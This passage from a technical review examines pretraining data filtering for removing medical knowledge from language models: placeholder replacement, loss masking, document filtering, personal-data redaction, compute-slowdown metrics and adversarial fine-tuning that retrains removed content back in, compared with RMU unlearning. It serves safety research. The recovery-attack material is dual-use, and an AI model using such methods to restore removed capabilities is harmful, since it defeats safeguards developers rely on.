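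Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely disease names. If the first sentence narrows them to two, it leaks log<sub>2</sub>(1000/2), or about 9 of the 10 bits needed to identify the disease. If the second narrows them to 500, it leaks one bit.

The length of the gap also leaks information, because Rathi and Radford use one placeholder for each token. If the captain's disease takes up four placeholders, and only one disease name in twenty is four tokens long, the 500 options shrink to 25, which adds another 4.3 bits.

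A partly hidden word would leak even more information, so when the researchers transferred their labels to a new tokenizer, they flagged a whole token if any part of it was labelled medical.

These figures are for a reader who already knows the list of diseases. A model that has never read the word "scurvy" cannot fill the gap with it, however strong the hints. But if the classifier misses "scurvy" on one page about sailors, the model might connect the name to gaps on other pages that are surrounded by facts about sailors and fruit. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

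The model can also learn the useful part of a fact without learning its name. Suppose the story about the sailors continues: "The captain gave them lemons, and within a week they were back at work." A classifier might reasonably flag nothing in that sentence. The model can then learn that sailors who go without fruit fall ill and that lemons cure them, which is most of what someone needs to know to treat the disease. As with loss masking, the remedy is to flag the whole passage, not just its technical terms.

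Placeholder replacement offers better protection than loss masking once a user supplies the name. Under loss masking, the model reads "scurvy" next to the mention of lemons and can link the two. Wang and colleagues' model similarly linked invented authors' names to facts about them without being trained to write the names. Placeholder replacement instead attaches the facts to a BLANK that looks the same for every disease, so a question about scurvy gives the model no obvious way to retrieve them, although a question about sailors might. This follows from the structure of the model, but no one has repeated the experiment with placeholders.

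### The cost to the rest of the text

Retained words often depend on flagged ones. For example, a biology textbook might say, "Penicillin stops bacteria from building cell walls. Plant cells have walls too." When the first sentence is visible, the second is easy to predict and teaches the model something about how plants and bacteria are alike. If the classifier flags the first sentence, the model has to predict "walls too" after a row of placeholders, where "too" refers to nothing. This gives the model a little practice in writing text that does not follow from what came before.

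The training text also becomes less like the text the model will process later. A real article that mixes medicine and biology has no blanks in it, so the biology will be surrounded by medical words the model has barely been trained on, instead of the blanks used in training.

Classifier mistakes also do more harm with placeholder replacement than with loss masking. When the classifier flags a harmless word, loss masking skips training the model to predict that one occurrence. Placeholder replacement also removes the word from the context of every later prediction. At the 59% precision of the earlier web-text example, about two in five placeholders would replace something harmless.

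This suggests that the best threshold is higher for replacement than for masking, since each false alarm does more damage. This is untested, because Rathi and Radford used loss masking when they varied the threshold to see how aggressive filtering affected larger models.

Glarou and Jaggi independently measured how much placeholder replacement raises loss on web documents with little medical content. They trained four models, replacing 15% of tokens for the three smaller ones and 20% for the largest, which had 1.03 billion parameters. Compared with unfiltered models, loss rose by 0.02 to 0.03 in the smaller models and by 0.06 in the largest, which raised perplexity by 2 to 3% and 6%. Because the largest model also had more of its text replaced, its bigger rise does not show that the effect grows with model size.

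On the same test, their document-filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered ones, with a loss 0.02 to 0.03 lower. The test favours document filtering because it uses the kind of document that the filter keeps, which is all the document-filtered models had trained on. The researchers also chose the 15% rate so that the general loss would match that of their own method, so the size of the increase partly reflects their choice. They did not train a model with loss masking, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase comes from the missing context and how much from having fewer words to train on.

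Finally, placeholder replacement still uses compute on the removed content, because each BLANK replaces one token and the model processes it like any other. If the filter flags 14% of tokens, a model trained on 36 billion tokens, like Rathi and Radford's largest, will process about 5 billion blanks. The model learns nothing from a page of only blanks, so a developer might as well drop entirely medical pages before replacing tokens.

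### Replacing personal data

Developers were redacting personal details from training text before researchers began removing whole subjects. Models trained on unredacted text repeat a noticeable share of these details. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested this in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, using Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public corpus of 383 billion tokens. They searched the corpus with pattern-matching rules for email addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on a network) and phone numbers. They checked about 1,000 matches by hand, and 483 were real personal details. They then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail and had it continue with its most probable words.

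The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%. The larger model reproduced 19.6% of email addresses, 14.2% of IP addresses, and 3 to 5% of phone numbers, though the phone figures rest on only six exact matches. The test didn't include a model that had never seen the text, so some of the matches may be addresses that a model could infer from the prompt, for example from a person's name and employer. The results support redaction but do not show how well any particular placeholder works.

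The same study shows that redaction can damage a lot of harmless text. The rules found about 1.28 million strings in the Pile that looked like North American phone numbers without a country code, but the manual check suggests that only about 278,000 of them were phone numbers. Replacing every match would therefore also remove about a million other numbers. One of these is 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, which starts with the Dallas area code, 214. A model trained on code with that number blanked out would get worse at an ordinary piece of programming.

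Subramani and colleagues note that Dolma, the open corpus behind the OLMo models, includes an anonymisation step that uses an older set of detectors. On the Pile, hardly any of the strings those detectors flagged as phone numbers were real phone numbers. If the detectors are no more accurate on Dolma, most of the strings that the step treated as phone numbers were something else.

Developers also use placeholders for content that is merely useless to a text model. When Reflection AI prepared programming notebooks for Beam, it replaced references to images and other media with short text placeholders. The aim was to clean up a messy format, and the placeholders could not leak anything secret.

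### Other ways to fill the gap

For removing a subject during pretraining, the published tests cover only one design: a single generic token, repeated once for each flagged token, which the model never learns to write. Glarou and Jaggi used the same design. A developer could choose differently on each point. Suppose that the classifier flags "insert the catheter" in "the nurse must insert the catheter before lunch":

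| Design | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| One placeholder per token | the nurse must BLANK BLANK BLANK before lunch |
| One placeholder per flagged phrase | the nurse must BLANK before lunch |
| Typed placeholder | the nurse must PROCEDURE before lunch |
| Realistic substitute | the nurse must fold the towels before lunch |
| Plain deletion | the nurse must before lunch |

Using **one placeholder per phrase** hides the length of the missing text and saves compute. If 14% of tokens are flagged, in phrases that average five tokens, the corpus becomes about 11% shorter. The drawback is that a missing word and a missing page get the same placeholder, so the model has no way to detect a long gap, after which the text has often changed subject. These points are inferred from how the method works, not from experimental results.

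**Typed placeholders** such as NAME or EMAIL keep the sentence easier to follow. The best evidence that they help comes from text a model read while answering, rather than text it was trained on. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency's support assistant, which looks up old support tickets and uses them to write answers. Its developers replaced usernames, project codes and other identifiers in the tickets with typed placeholders, making 64,701 replacements across 81% of the tickets in one pass alone. The answers improved on the developers' evaluation. The model had tended to copy real values from old tickets into new answers, but with placeholders it wrote a template for the user to fill in.

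Typed placeholders are riskier for a subject like medicine. A model could learn the structure of medical reasoning from sentences like "the doctor prescribed DRUG for DISEASE" and then need only the names to complete it. If ten types are equally common, each label also reveals about 3.3 bits of information about the word it replaces.

*RAGAL* also reports a problem that could affect any replacement system. Two common Romanian words got into its list of usernames by mistake, and the system blanked them out everywhere for eleven days before anyone noticed, damaging about 3,000 passages. An error in a list or classifier can remove every copy of a word, whereas random errors leave most copies intact. Checks found no remaining matches for the targeted patterns, but the assistant later revealed a technician's full name, which none of the patterns covered.

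**Realistic substitutes.** *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing data for the later stages of training, replaces names with invented ones. Each person keeps the same false name throughout a training example but gets a new one in the next, so that nobody can link examples to each other. *CuratorKIT* argues that replacing "John Smith" with a generic label, unlike a plausible name, damages the document's structure and worsens the questions and answers generated from it. The argument is sensible, but no measurement is given to support it.

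A substitute can accidentally repeat the information it is meant to hide. As part of a method for reducing leaks from fine-tuned models, *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) compares three ways of generating substitutes for personal details: realistic values, meaningless pseudo-words, and a mix of the two. The program redrew any value that shared a word with the real personal data, up to 50 times. After that, 1,877 of the realistic values and 1,845 of the mixed ones still overlapped with the real data, but none of the pseudo-words did. Most of the shared words were common ones, such as email domains and state names, so the overlap is less alarming than the count suggests.

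Realistic substitutes seem a poor choice for medicine. A false phone number doesn't teach the model a false general fact, but a false drug name turns a true sentence into bad medical advice. The model learns to give that advice if the loss on the substitute counts, and even if that loss is masked, it still reads the false statement and learns to continue from it. A developer who wants the model to know nothing about a subject would get one with confident false beliefs about it.

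Plain deletion saves the most compute and leaves no marker, but it puts the words on either side of the deleted text next to each other. In the last row of the table, the model is trained as usual to write "before" directly after "must". With a placeholder, it learns to write "before" after BLANK, which never appears when the model is in use. Deletion therefore works better for whole sentences or paragraphs, because the remaining text is still grammatical.

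Rathi and Radford mask the loss on the placeholder, so the model isn't trained to predict it. Without the mask, the model would learn to predict BLANK wherever flagged text was likely. In the earlier example, where "catheter" followed "the nurse rinsed the" half the time, the model would learn a probability of 50% for BLANK, 30% for "cup" and 20% for "tray".

Training the model to predict BLANK need not spoil its answers. If the developer blocks BLANK during generation and rescales the other probabilities, "cup" gets 60% and "tray" 40%, the same as under masking. The probability of BLANK would also serve as a warning that the conversation is heading towards the removed subject. But the model would use part of its training to learn a token that carries no content, and anyone with the weights could use the same probability to find the gaps in its knowledge. Ordinary training programs treat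 a placeholder like any other word unless configured otherwise, so someone who redacts a corpus and passes it to one makes this choice by default.

### When the marker itself becomes a cue

A study of medical images raises the possibility that a placeholder could encourage the memorisation it is meant to prevent. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, examined MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with written reports. Before releasing it, the curators had used a run of underscores to replace details that could identify patients. Dutt tested RadEdit, an existing model that was trained on the collection and generates X-rays from captions.

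RadEdit is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of *T* steps until a picture remains. At every step it predicts the noise, *ε*, from the current picture *x<sub>t</sub>* and the caption. Dutt scored each caption *p* by comparing that prediction with the one for an empty caption, ∅:

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \varepsilon(x_t, p) - \varepsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\right\rVert$$

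A high score means that the caption largely determines the picture, whatever noise the model started from. Earlier research had found this to be typical of memorised captions. Dutt treated the top 1% of captions as memorised and measured how much each token in them contributed. The redaction marker contributed the most. It appeared in 21,373 different captions, and Dutt suggests that because it is so distinctive and frequent, the model can form false associations between it and particular images.

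The evidence that the marker causes the memorisation is weaker. The score measures memorisation only indirectly, without checking whether a generated picture matches a real patient's X-ray. In Dutt's example, the marker follows "compared to" and presumably hides the date of an earlier scan. Captions with a marker may therefore tend to be detailed follow-up reports, which could be easier to memorise for other reasons. Thousands of captions also share the marker, so it cannot identify a single picture without the words around it.

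Dutt also changed the captions when generating pictures, either replacing the marker with random words or numbers or deleting it. Pictures generated from the same caption still resembled each other closely, with an average distance between them of 0.42 to 0.45, compared with 0.38 when the marker was present. Dutt concludes that the problem has to be fixed in training, but the result is equally consistent with the rest of the caption being enough to trigger the memorised picture. Dutt did not train a new model on captions without the marker, which would help to settle the question.

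It is also unknown whether language models behave the same way. An unusual pattern of blanks could distinguish one document from others and help the model reproduce the visible words that follow. That would matter for personal data, because a reproduced passage might identify someone even with the name removed. It would matter less when the aim is to remove medical content, because the model would be reproducing words the developer had chosen to keep.

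Dutt recommends that curators vary the marker instead of using the same one throughout a dataset. For a language model, this would mean drawing each placeholder at random from a small set of special tokens, which would be very easy to try. The choice must not depend on the hidden word, since otherwise the marker would leak information about it.

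## Measuring what was removed and what was kept

A filtered model should do badly on the forget set and about as well as an unfiltered model on everything else. To check this, researchers measure the model's loss on held-out text, test it with exam questions and evaluate answers it writes itself. The ranking of the three removal methods depends on the measure, and each measure can be misleading.

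### Turning a loss into compute

A medical loss of 3.1 means little on its own. Rathi and Radford convert it into a compute slowdown by asking how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. Suppose that four unfiltered models of increasing size have these invented losses:

| Training compute, in arbitrary units | Loss on medical text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.40 |
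| 100 | 2.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 15%, so the points form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In this example, a filtered model used 1,000 units of compute and has a medical loss of 3.13.

1. Find 3.13 on the unfiltered line. It lies between 3.40 and 2.89, about halfway on a logarithmic scale.
2. Find the compute at that point. Halfway between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic scale is about 32 units.
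3. Divide the filtered model's compute by that number. The slowdown is 1,000/32, or about 31.

In symbols, if *C<sub>f</sub>* is the filtered model's compute and *C<sub>b</sub>* is the compute at which the unfiltered baseline has the same loss,

$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b} \quad\text{where}\quad L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f)$$

Rathi and Radford's appendix gives the inverse fraction, *C<sub>b</sub>*/*C<sub>f</sub>*, which would be 0.03 in this example. But the reported factors are all greater than 1, so they follow the formula above, and a larger number means more thorough removal.

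Loss falls so slowly with compute that a modest difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. In the example, the filtered model's medical loss of 4.59 is less than twice the unfiltered model's 2.46, but it corresponds to a slowdown of about 7,000 times.

The same calculation on retained text shows how much filtering slows the learning of what was kept. Glarou and Jaggi's largest placeholder model had a loss 0.06 higher than the unfiltered model on general web text. On the invented line above, a rise from 2.46 to 2.52 is a slowdown of 1.4, so the unfiltered model could reach the same loss with about 29% less training compute. The real figure depends on the slope of the line for general text, but a 2% rise in loss wastes more than 2% of the compute.

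### How far the data support a factor of 7,000

For their 1.8-billion-parameter models, Rathi and Radford report a slowdown on medical text of about 30× for document filtering and more than 7,000× for placeholder replacement. Loss masking also caused a larger slowdown than document filtering, because both token methods consistently gave a higher medical loss.

These factors are easier to picture as model sizes. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model twice as large reads twice as much text and does twice as much work on each token, so compute grows with the square of the size. An unfiltered model with the same medical loss therefore has

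$$N_b = \frac{N_f}{\sqrt{S}}$$

parameters, where *N<sub>f</sub>* is the size of the filtered model. The document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The placeholder model does about as well as one with 22 million.

The smallest model in the main comparison has 61 million parameters. The largest has 1,816 million and used about 890 times as much compute ((1,816/61)² ≈ 886). A line drawn through the unfiltered models can therefore give slowdowns of up to about 890 times without extrapolation. A larger slowdown means that the filtered model did worse on medical text than the smallest unfiltered model. To say how much worse in terms of compute, the researchers would need to train a smaller baseline or extend the line past the data.

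They probably had a smaller baseline. They describe the calculation as interpolation, and their list of architectures includes a 13-million-parameter model, the size they used for the weak classifier. They also say their models span two orders of magnitude, which fits a range from 13 million to 1.8 billion parameters (a factor of 140) better than one starting at 61 million (a factor of 30). A 13-million-parameter baseline would widen the compute range to about 19,500 and put 7,000 well inside it. This evidence is indirect, because they may have used the 13-million-parameter size only for the classifier.

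Such a small model makes a poor reference point, even if it was used. Its vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, at 128 numbers each, takes up 12.8 million parameters, leaving less than half a million for the two layers that process the text. A slowdown of several hundred times for placeholder replacement looks solid, but the figure of 7,000 is a rougher estimate.

### What a high loss can hide

As the derivation for loss masking showed, masking raises the loss on flagged words even if the model still knows what they mean. Placeholder replacement masks the same targets, so it also looks more effective when researchers measure removal by loss. Document filtering benefits less from this measure because the model still learns to predict the medical words in the documents that are kept.

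This effect can be large. Suppose a model still has as much medical knowledge as the unfiltered model in the example but gives every flagged word a tenth of the probability it should have. Each flagged word then adds 2.30 to the loss. If half the tokens in the medical test text are flagged, the mean loss rises by 1.15, from 2.46 to 3.61, which counts as a slowdown of more than 200.

A multiple-choice question about which of four drugs treats an infection can test whether a model's high loss comes only from assigning lower probability to medical words. All four drug names are flagged, so that effect alone would make them less likely by the same factor and leave the correct one ranked first. If the model also fails the question, its high loss has some further cause.

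### Exam questions

Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on question formats and then tested the models on such questions. The filtered models all scored near chance on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, the Indian and American medical exams. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical subjects of MMLU.

On the biology subjects of MMLU, the token-filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. Token filtering had no effect on scores in other sciences or non-science subjects. Across the retained subjects, the token-filtered and document-filtered models scored about the same, so the extra loss of medical knowledge did not measurably reduce general knowledge.

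The researchers also tested the models with the cloze method before the question training. The filtered models again scored around chance on medicine and roughly matched the baseline elsewhere. This agreement matters because the two formats can give different results, as they did for O'Brien and colleagues.

The exams have too few questions to measure small differences well. Glarou and Jaggi count 454 questions in MMLU's two biology subjects, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and the real loss in biology could be close to zero or several points. MedQA-USMLE has 1,273 questions and a margin of about 2.4 points for scores near chance, so some of the gap between document and token filtering on that exam could also be luck.

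Exam scores also cannot fall much below chance. An unfiltered model with 22 million parameters would fail a medical licensing exam, and one with 330 million would probably not do much better. The exams can therefore be used to confirm that much medical ability is gone, but not to distinguish a 300-fold slowdown from a 7,000-fold one.

### Answers in the model's own words

Consumer health questions are easier than licensing exams, but the model has to produce the answer itself. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge models' answers to these questions. According to their chart's caption, the token-filtered model gave correct answers up to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model, and relevant and coherent answers three times less often. Their main text gives different factors, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Document filtering also made the answers worse, but by less.

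A twentyfold fall means that at most 5% of the filtered model's answers were correct, even if the unfiltered model answered every question correctly. That is low, given how lenient the judge was about relevance.

The drop in coherence makes this result harder to interpret. The judge was prompted to ignore logic and check only whether an answer read like normal English. A model that fails this test two times in three often produces broken text, such as an answer that calls bone cysts a type of bacteria and then repeats the word "bacteria" over and over. The model may therefore have gotten some answers wrong because it couldn't write coherently, not because it lacked the facts. This distinction hardly matters to a developer who wants to prevent misuse, but it means the free answers measure knowledge less directly than the exams do.

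One of the printed questions is how to treat an arterial thrombus. The unfiltered model's answer began by defining this as "a blood clot that forms in an artery", while the loss-masked model's answer called it "a type of infection that affects the heart and liver". The document-filtered model's answer correctly included blood thinners, but also physical therapy. For lung cancer, the document-filtered model listed chemotherapy, radiation and surgery as treatments, while the placeholder model listed regular lung cleaning and keeping the lungs out of sunlight. These are only a few examples, but they fit the pattern in the scores.

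On 3,000 general instructions with no medical content, all models did about equally well. Filtering seemed to lower quality very slightly, but this test used only one random seed.

Here are the before-attack results for the 1.8-billion-parameter models side by side:

| Measure | Document filtering | Loss masking | Placeholder replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slowdown on medical text | About 30 | More than document filtering | More than 7,000 |
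| Unfiltered model with the same medical loss | About 330M | Smaller than 330M | About 22M |
| MedMCQA | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| MedQA-USMLE | Near chance | Near chance, slightly lower | Near chance, slightly lower |
| MMLU, medicine | Lower than unfiltered | Lower than document filtering | Lower than document filtering |
| MMLU, biology | Similar to the token methods | Slightly lower than unfiltered | Slightly lower than unfiltered |
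| MMLU, other subjects | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Correct answers to health questions | Fewer | Fewer still, by a factor of up to 20 | Fewer still, by a factor of up to 20 |
| General instructions | Very slightly worse at most | Very slightly worse at most | Very slightly worse at most |

### An independent comparison

Glarou and Jaggi compared document filtering with placeholder replacement, but not with loss masking, at four model sizes. Their models were too small for exam accuracy to be informative, so they measured the loss on the correct answer text, given only the question. This "task loss" can fall as a model improves, even if the model still picks the wrong answer. The table gives the increase in task loss over an unfiltered model of the same size.

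| Model size | Medicine, document filtering | Medicine, replacement | Biology, document filtering | Biology, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224M | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521M | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1.03B | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

Raising *e* to the power of each increase in task loss gives the factor by which the answers became less likely. In the largest models, document filtering made each token of a correct medical answer about 3.6 times less likely on average, and replacement made it about 21 times less likely. For biology, the factors were 1.6 and 2.7. On the other MMLU subjects, task loss rose by only 0.03 with document filtering and 0.12 with replacement.

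This confirms that replacement removes more medicine than document filtering, but the biology figures are less favourable to replacement than Rathi and Radford's exam scores. At every size, both methods raised the medical task loss roughly three to four times as much as the biology task loss. Replacement removed about twice as much medicine as document filtering but also damaged biology about twice as much, so by this ratio it was no more precise.

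The ratio is not a fair test of precision, because the two methods removed different amounts of medicine. A document filter would have to drop much more text to match the placeholder model's medical loss, and the damage to biology might then grow faster than the benefit. Rathi and Radford compared the methods at equal medical loss by sweeping thresholds at 521 million parameters, and token filtering did less damage to biology.

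Glarou and Jaggi also filtered aggressively. Their token classifier had its best F1 score when it flagged 9.2% of tokens, but they hid 15 to 20%. Many of the extra tokens were presumably not medical, and most of these false positives would be in biology. Their document filter caught 99% of the medical documents but also caught many harmless ones.

Task loss, like any loss, has the weakness described above. A biology answer that contains a word such as "virus" or "hormone" becomes less likely if training masked that word elsewhere, even if the model has retained the biology. Glarou and Jaggi did not report whether their models still ranked the right answer above the wrong ones, which would distinguish lost biology knowledge from a lower probability of the masked words.

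### What remains inside the model

Low loss on retained text suggests that a model's general representations are intact, but an average can hide damage in narrow fields. If filtering raises the loss by 1.0 on a field that makes up 1% of the test text, the average rises by only 0.01. The fields closest to the removed subject are most at risk, and they are too small to change the average much.

Losses on different collections of text are also hard to compare. In Glarou and Jaggi's 113-million-parameter models, document filtering raised the loss on bioRxiv biology abstracts about 1.3 times as much as it raised the loss on PubMed articles. Abstracts are dense with technical terms, while full medical articles also contain a lot of ordinary prose that any model can predict. This is a likelier explanation than the filter damaging biology more than medicine. Rathi and Radford partly avoided this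 problem by removing unrelated tokens from their test texts. The exam-style questions, which are more comparable with each other, show the expected order, with more damage to medicine than to biology.

For a more direct view of the representations, Rathi and Radford trained probes on each model to separate medical from non-medical tokens. The probes on filtered models were only slightly less accurate than those on the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Token-filtered models were much worse, however, at distinguishing branches of medicine. A model can apparently encode that a word is medical without encoding what it means. It might only encode that the word is unfamiliar.

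These probes do not test for particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi leave to future work whether removal methods differ in the knowledge that remains or in how the model organises it. One test would be to train a probe to tell painkillers from antibiotics using only the hidden states for each drug's name. The earlier derivation implies that this probe would work better on a loss-masked model than on a placeholder model. If it does, two models with the same exam score could hold quite different amounts of medical information.

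### Keeping names as context or taking them out

*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal, 2025) offers a rare direct comparison of these two designs on personal data. The study adapted existing models to a small dataset rather than pretraining new ones. The dataset was 928 hospital discharge summaries in which realistic substitutes replaced the patients' real details. The models were of the BERT type, which learn to fill in words hidden anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one.

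The researchers compared three kinds of training:

- Ordinary training hides words at random, including names and other identifiers, and trains the model to fill them in.
- Pseudonymised training first replaces names, dates, phone numbers and similar direct identifiers with an "X". This is close to placeholder replacement.
- Context-only training leaves every identifier in the text but never asks the model to fill one in. This is close to loss masking.

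The context-only version also protected indirect identifiers, which the researchers defined as words that appear in only one patient's records. A rare diagnosis, for example, can identify a patient as surely as a surname can. These words were 60% of the distinct words in the collection but less than 3% of all word occurrences, so leaving them out as targets excluded little of the training text.

After 16 passes over the data, an ordinarily trained RoBERTa Large (about 340 million parameters) filled in 83% of hidden words correctly. Pseudonymised training reduced this to 79%, which the researchers attribute to the missing context. The context-only model also kept its accuracy high. All three versions scored the same on two later tasks, classifying patients' smoking status and obesity-related conditions.

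To measure privacy, the researchers counted how many identifiers a model never produced when filling in words. The share was about 99% for the context-only model and about 94% for the pseudonymised one. They also tried to work out which patients' records a model had trained on, by counting how many of each patient's indirect identifiers it produced. With the threshold set so that the attack wrongly named 1% of outsiders, it correctly identified these shares of the patients in the training data:

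| Model | Ordinary | Pseudonymised | Context-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.9% | 15.3% | 1.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 13.3% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| RoBERTa Large | 31.1% | 26.6% | 2.3% |

The comparison does not show that keeping names as context is more private than removing them, because the pseudonymised text still contained the indirect identifiers and the model trained on them as usual. Boutet and colleagues attribute the difference in their privacy score to this. A fairer baseline would replace both direct and indirect identifiers with an "X".

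The measures also favour the context-only method, for the same reason that loss favours masking. They count how often a model writes an identifier, which the method trains it not to do, but they do not test what the model has learned from reading one. If a record mentions a patient's name and "diabetes", context-only training can hide "diabetes" and train the model to predict it from text that includes the name. Someone who knows the name could then ask the model for the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues' model learned facts about invented authors in much the same way. Pseudonymised training breaks the link between the name and the diagnosis, so the ranking might reverse for this kind of attack.

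The finding about usefulness is easier to apply to token filtering. Removing only direct identifiers from the context measurably reduced usefulness, and a filter that replaces a whole subject with placeholders removes much more.

### Whether filtering works better in larger models

Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. The evidence is that a filtered model's medical loss falls more slowly with added compute than an unfiltered model's does. If both follow power laws, with *L<sub>b</sub>* = *aC*<sup>−α</sup> for the baseline and *L<sub>f</sub>* = *bC*<sup>−β</sup> for the filtered models, and β is smaller than α, then setting the two losses equal gives

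$$S = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

The exponent of *C* is positive, so the slowdown grows with compute. If β were half of α, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger.

But the same hundredfold increase would also make the filtered model as good at medicine as an unfiltered model with ten times more compute than before. The filtered model still learns medicine as it grows, only more slowly. "More effective" describes how far it falls behind an unfiltered model of the same size. A developer who needs to keep a model below some dangerous level of ability needs to know how much the model has learned instead.

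Glarou and Jaggi's results are broadly compatible with the trend. When they hid 15% of tokens, the extra medical task loss from replacement rose from 2.39 in their smallest model to 2.61 in the one with 521 million parameters. The further rise to 3.04 coincided with the switch to hiding 20%. The extra loss from document filtering was roughly the same at all four model sizes.

The slowdown can grow even when the gap in loss stays the same. In the invented example at the start of this section, a filtered model whose loss is always 0.40 higher has a slowdown of about 5 at 10 units of compute and about 8 at 1,000 units, because the unfiltered line gets flatter and each further reduction in loss takes more compute. Glarou and Jaggi did not calculate slowdowns, so their figures can't be used to check the size of Rathi and Radford's effect.

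The main reason to doubt the trend is that larger models may learn a great deal from the little targeted content that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford themselves suggest that the curve could be U-shaped, because a sufficiently capable model might pick up a dangerous ability from a few missed samples or from examples that a search tool puts in its prompt. Glarou and Jaggi cite Shilov and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's loss on the removed subject falls quickly once even a few documents get past a filter.

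The amount of targeted text that the classifier misses also grows with the size of the training corpus. In the earlier worked example, 14% of tokens were medical and the classifier missed a tenth of them, so 1.4% of the corpus was leaked medical text. At that rate, Rathi and Radford's largest model would have trained on about 500 million leaked tokens, and Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens would include about 330 billion. That is more than 60 times the total medical text in the corpus of Rathi and Radford's largest model before filtering.

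These figures are rough because Beam's training text is not FineWeb-Edu and leaked text is less useful than its volume suggests. Much of it would be stray words with the rest of the sentence masked or blanked out, and much would repeat the same common facts. But if a filter misses a constant share of the targeted text, a larger model trained on more text has more leaked material to learn from and a greater capacity to learn it. A developer who trains on ten times as much text has to cut the missed share to a tenth to keep the leak the same size. Lowering the filter's threshold would help, and although this also removes harmless text, the loss hurts larger models less.

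Both teams also measured the trend at only one ratio of training text to model size, about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use much more text, because a small model trained on a lot of text takes less compute to run than a larger one. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. At the same leakage rate, a model with that ratio would be trained on more than 90 times as much leaked text per parameter as the models in these experiments.

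The largest filtered model with published results on dangerous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model, still scored near chance on cloze questions after training on 550 billion tokens. This is somewhat reassuring about document filtering on a narrow subject, but results at one model size don't show how filtering's effectiveness changes with scale. Rathi and Radford call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. They also argue that filtering would remain useful even if it became less effective at larger scales, because a model that has to work out a dangerous answer step by step, instead of recalling it, writes out much more of its reasoning. A safety classifier that reads this reasoning then has more chances to catch the request.

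## Testing whether the content can be trained back in

A filtered model that fails medical questions might pass them after a little more training. In adversarial fine-tuning, researchers act as the attacker to measure how much training this takes. They fine-tune the filtered model on text from the forget set and count the training tokens needed for it to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does.

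### How the test works

Let *L<sub>b</sub>* be the unfiltered model's loss on held-out medical text, and *L<sub>f</sub>(t)* the filtered model's loss after *t* tokens of medical fine-tuning. The number of tokens to recovery is

$$T = \min\{\,t : L_f(t) \le L_b\,\}$$

Suppose the unfiltered model has a loss of 2.50. An attacker fine-tunes two other models, one trained with document filtering and one trained normally and then altered with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's representations of forget-set text. Each fine-tuning step uses 40,000 tokens. The losses below are invented, but real attacks have produced the same pattern.

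| Tokens read | Document-filtered model | RMU model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.10 | 10.00 |
| 40,000 | 2.85 | 4.10 |
| 80,000 | 2.66 | 2.70 |
| 120,000 | 2.53 | 2.48 |
| 160,000 | 2.47 | 2.44 |

The RMU model starts far worse at medicine but recovers first, after 120,000 tokens compared with 160,000. The loss before an attack is therefore a poor guide to how long a defence lasts.

The count also depends on the attacker's skill. The learning rate sets how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each step, and a badly chosen one can make any defence look strong. Rathi and Radford tried a range of rates on each model and used the one that recovered the medical content fastest, as did Glarou and Jaggi.

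The test matters most for models with published weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies or stop anyone from retraining them. A company that keeps its weights private decides who may fine-tune its model and on what. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the test is still useful to such a company, because a capability that is hard to train back in was probably absent from the model, not just suppressed.

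### Filtering compared with unlearning

RMU is the usual comparison in these tests. It fine-tunes a finished model to minimise

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

*h* is the model's activations at a middle layer, *h*<sub>0</sub> is those activations before unlearning, *x<sub>f</sub>* is forget-set text and *x<sub>r</sub>* is retain-set text. The term containing the random vector *u* pulls the activations for medical text towards a meaningless point, and *c* sets how far. The term weighted by *α* keeps the activations for other text where they were.

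Rathi and Radford applied RMU to unfiltered models, using PubMed articles as the forget set and old books from Project Gutenberg as the retain set. They then fine-tuned these models and the filtered ones on other medical articles. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models took longer to recover than the RMU model under every method:

| Method | Tokens to recovery, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
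| RMU on an unfiltered model | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Placeholder replacement | 13 |

The RMU model began with a medical loss of about 10.7, roughly three times that of the placeholder model. Guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.5, so RMU had made the model almost useless on medical text. Yet most of the damage disappeared within a couple of fine-tuning steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. The RMU model probably recovered faster because RMU changed parts of only three of its 32 layers and left the medical knowledge in the rest of the network intact, so fine-tuning only had to undo those changes rather than teach the subject, as it did with the filtered models.

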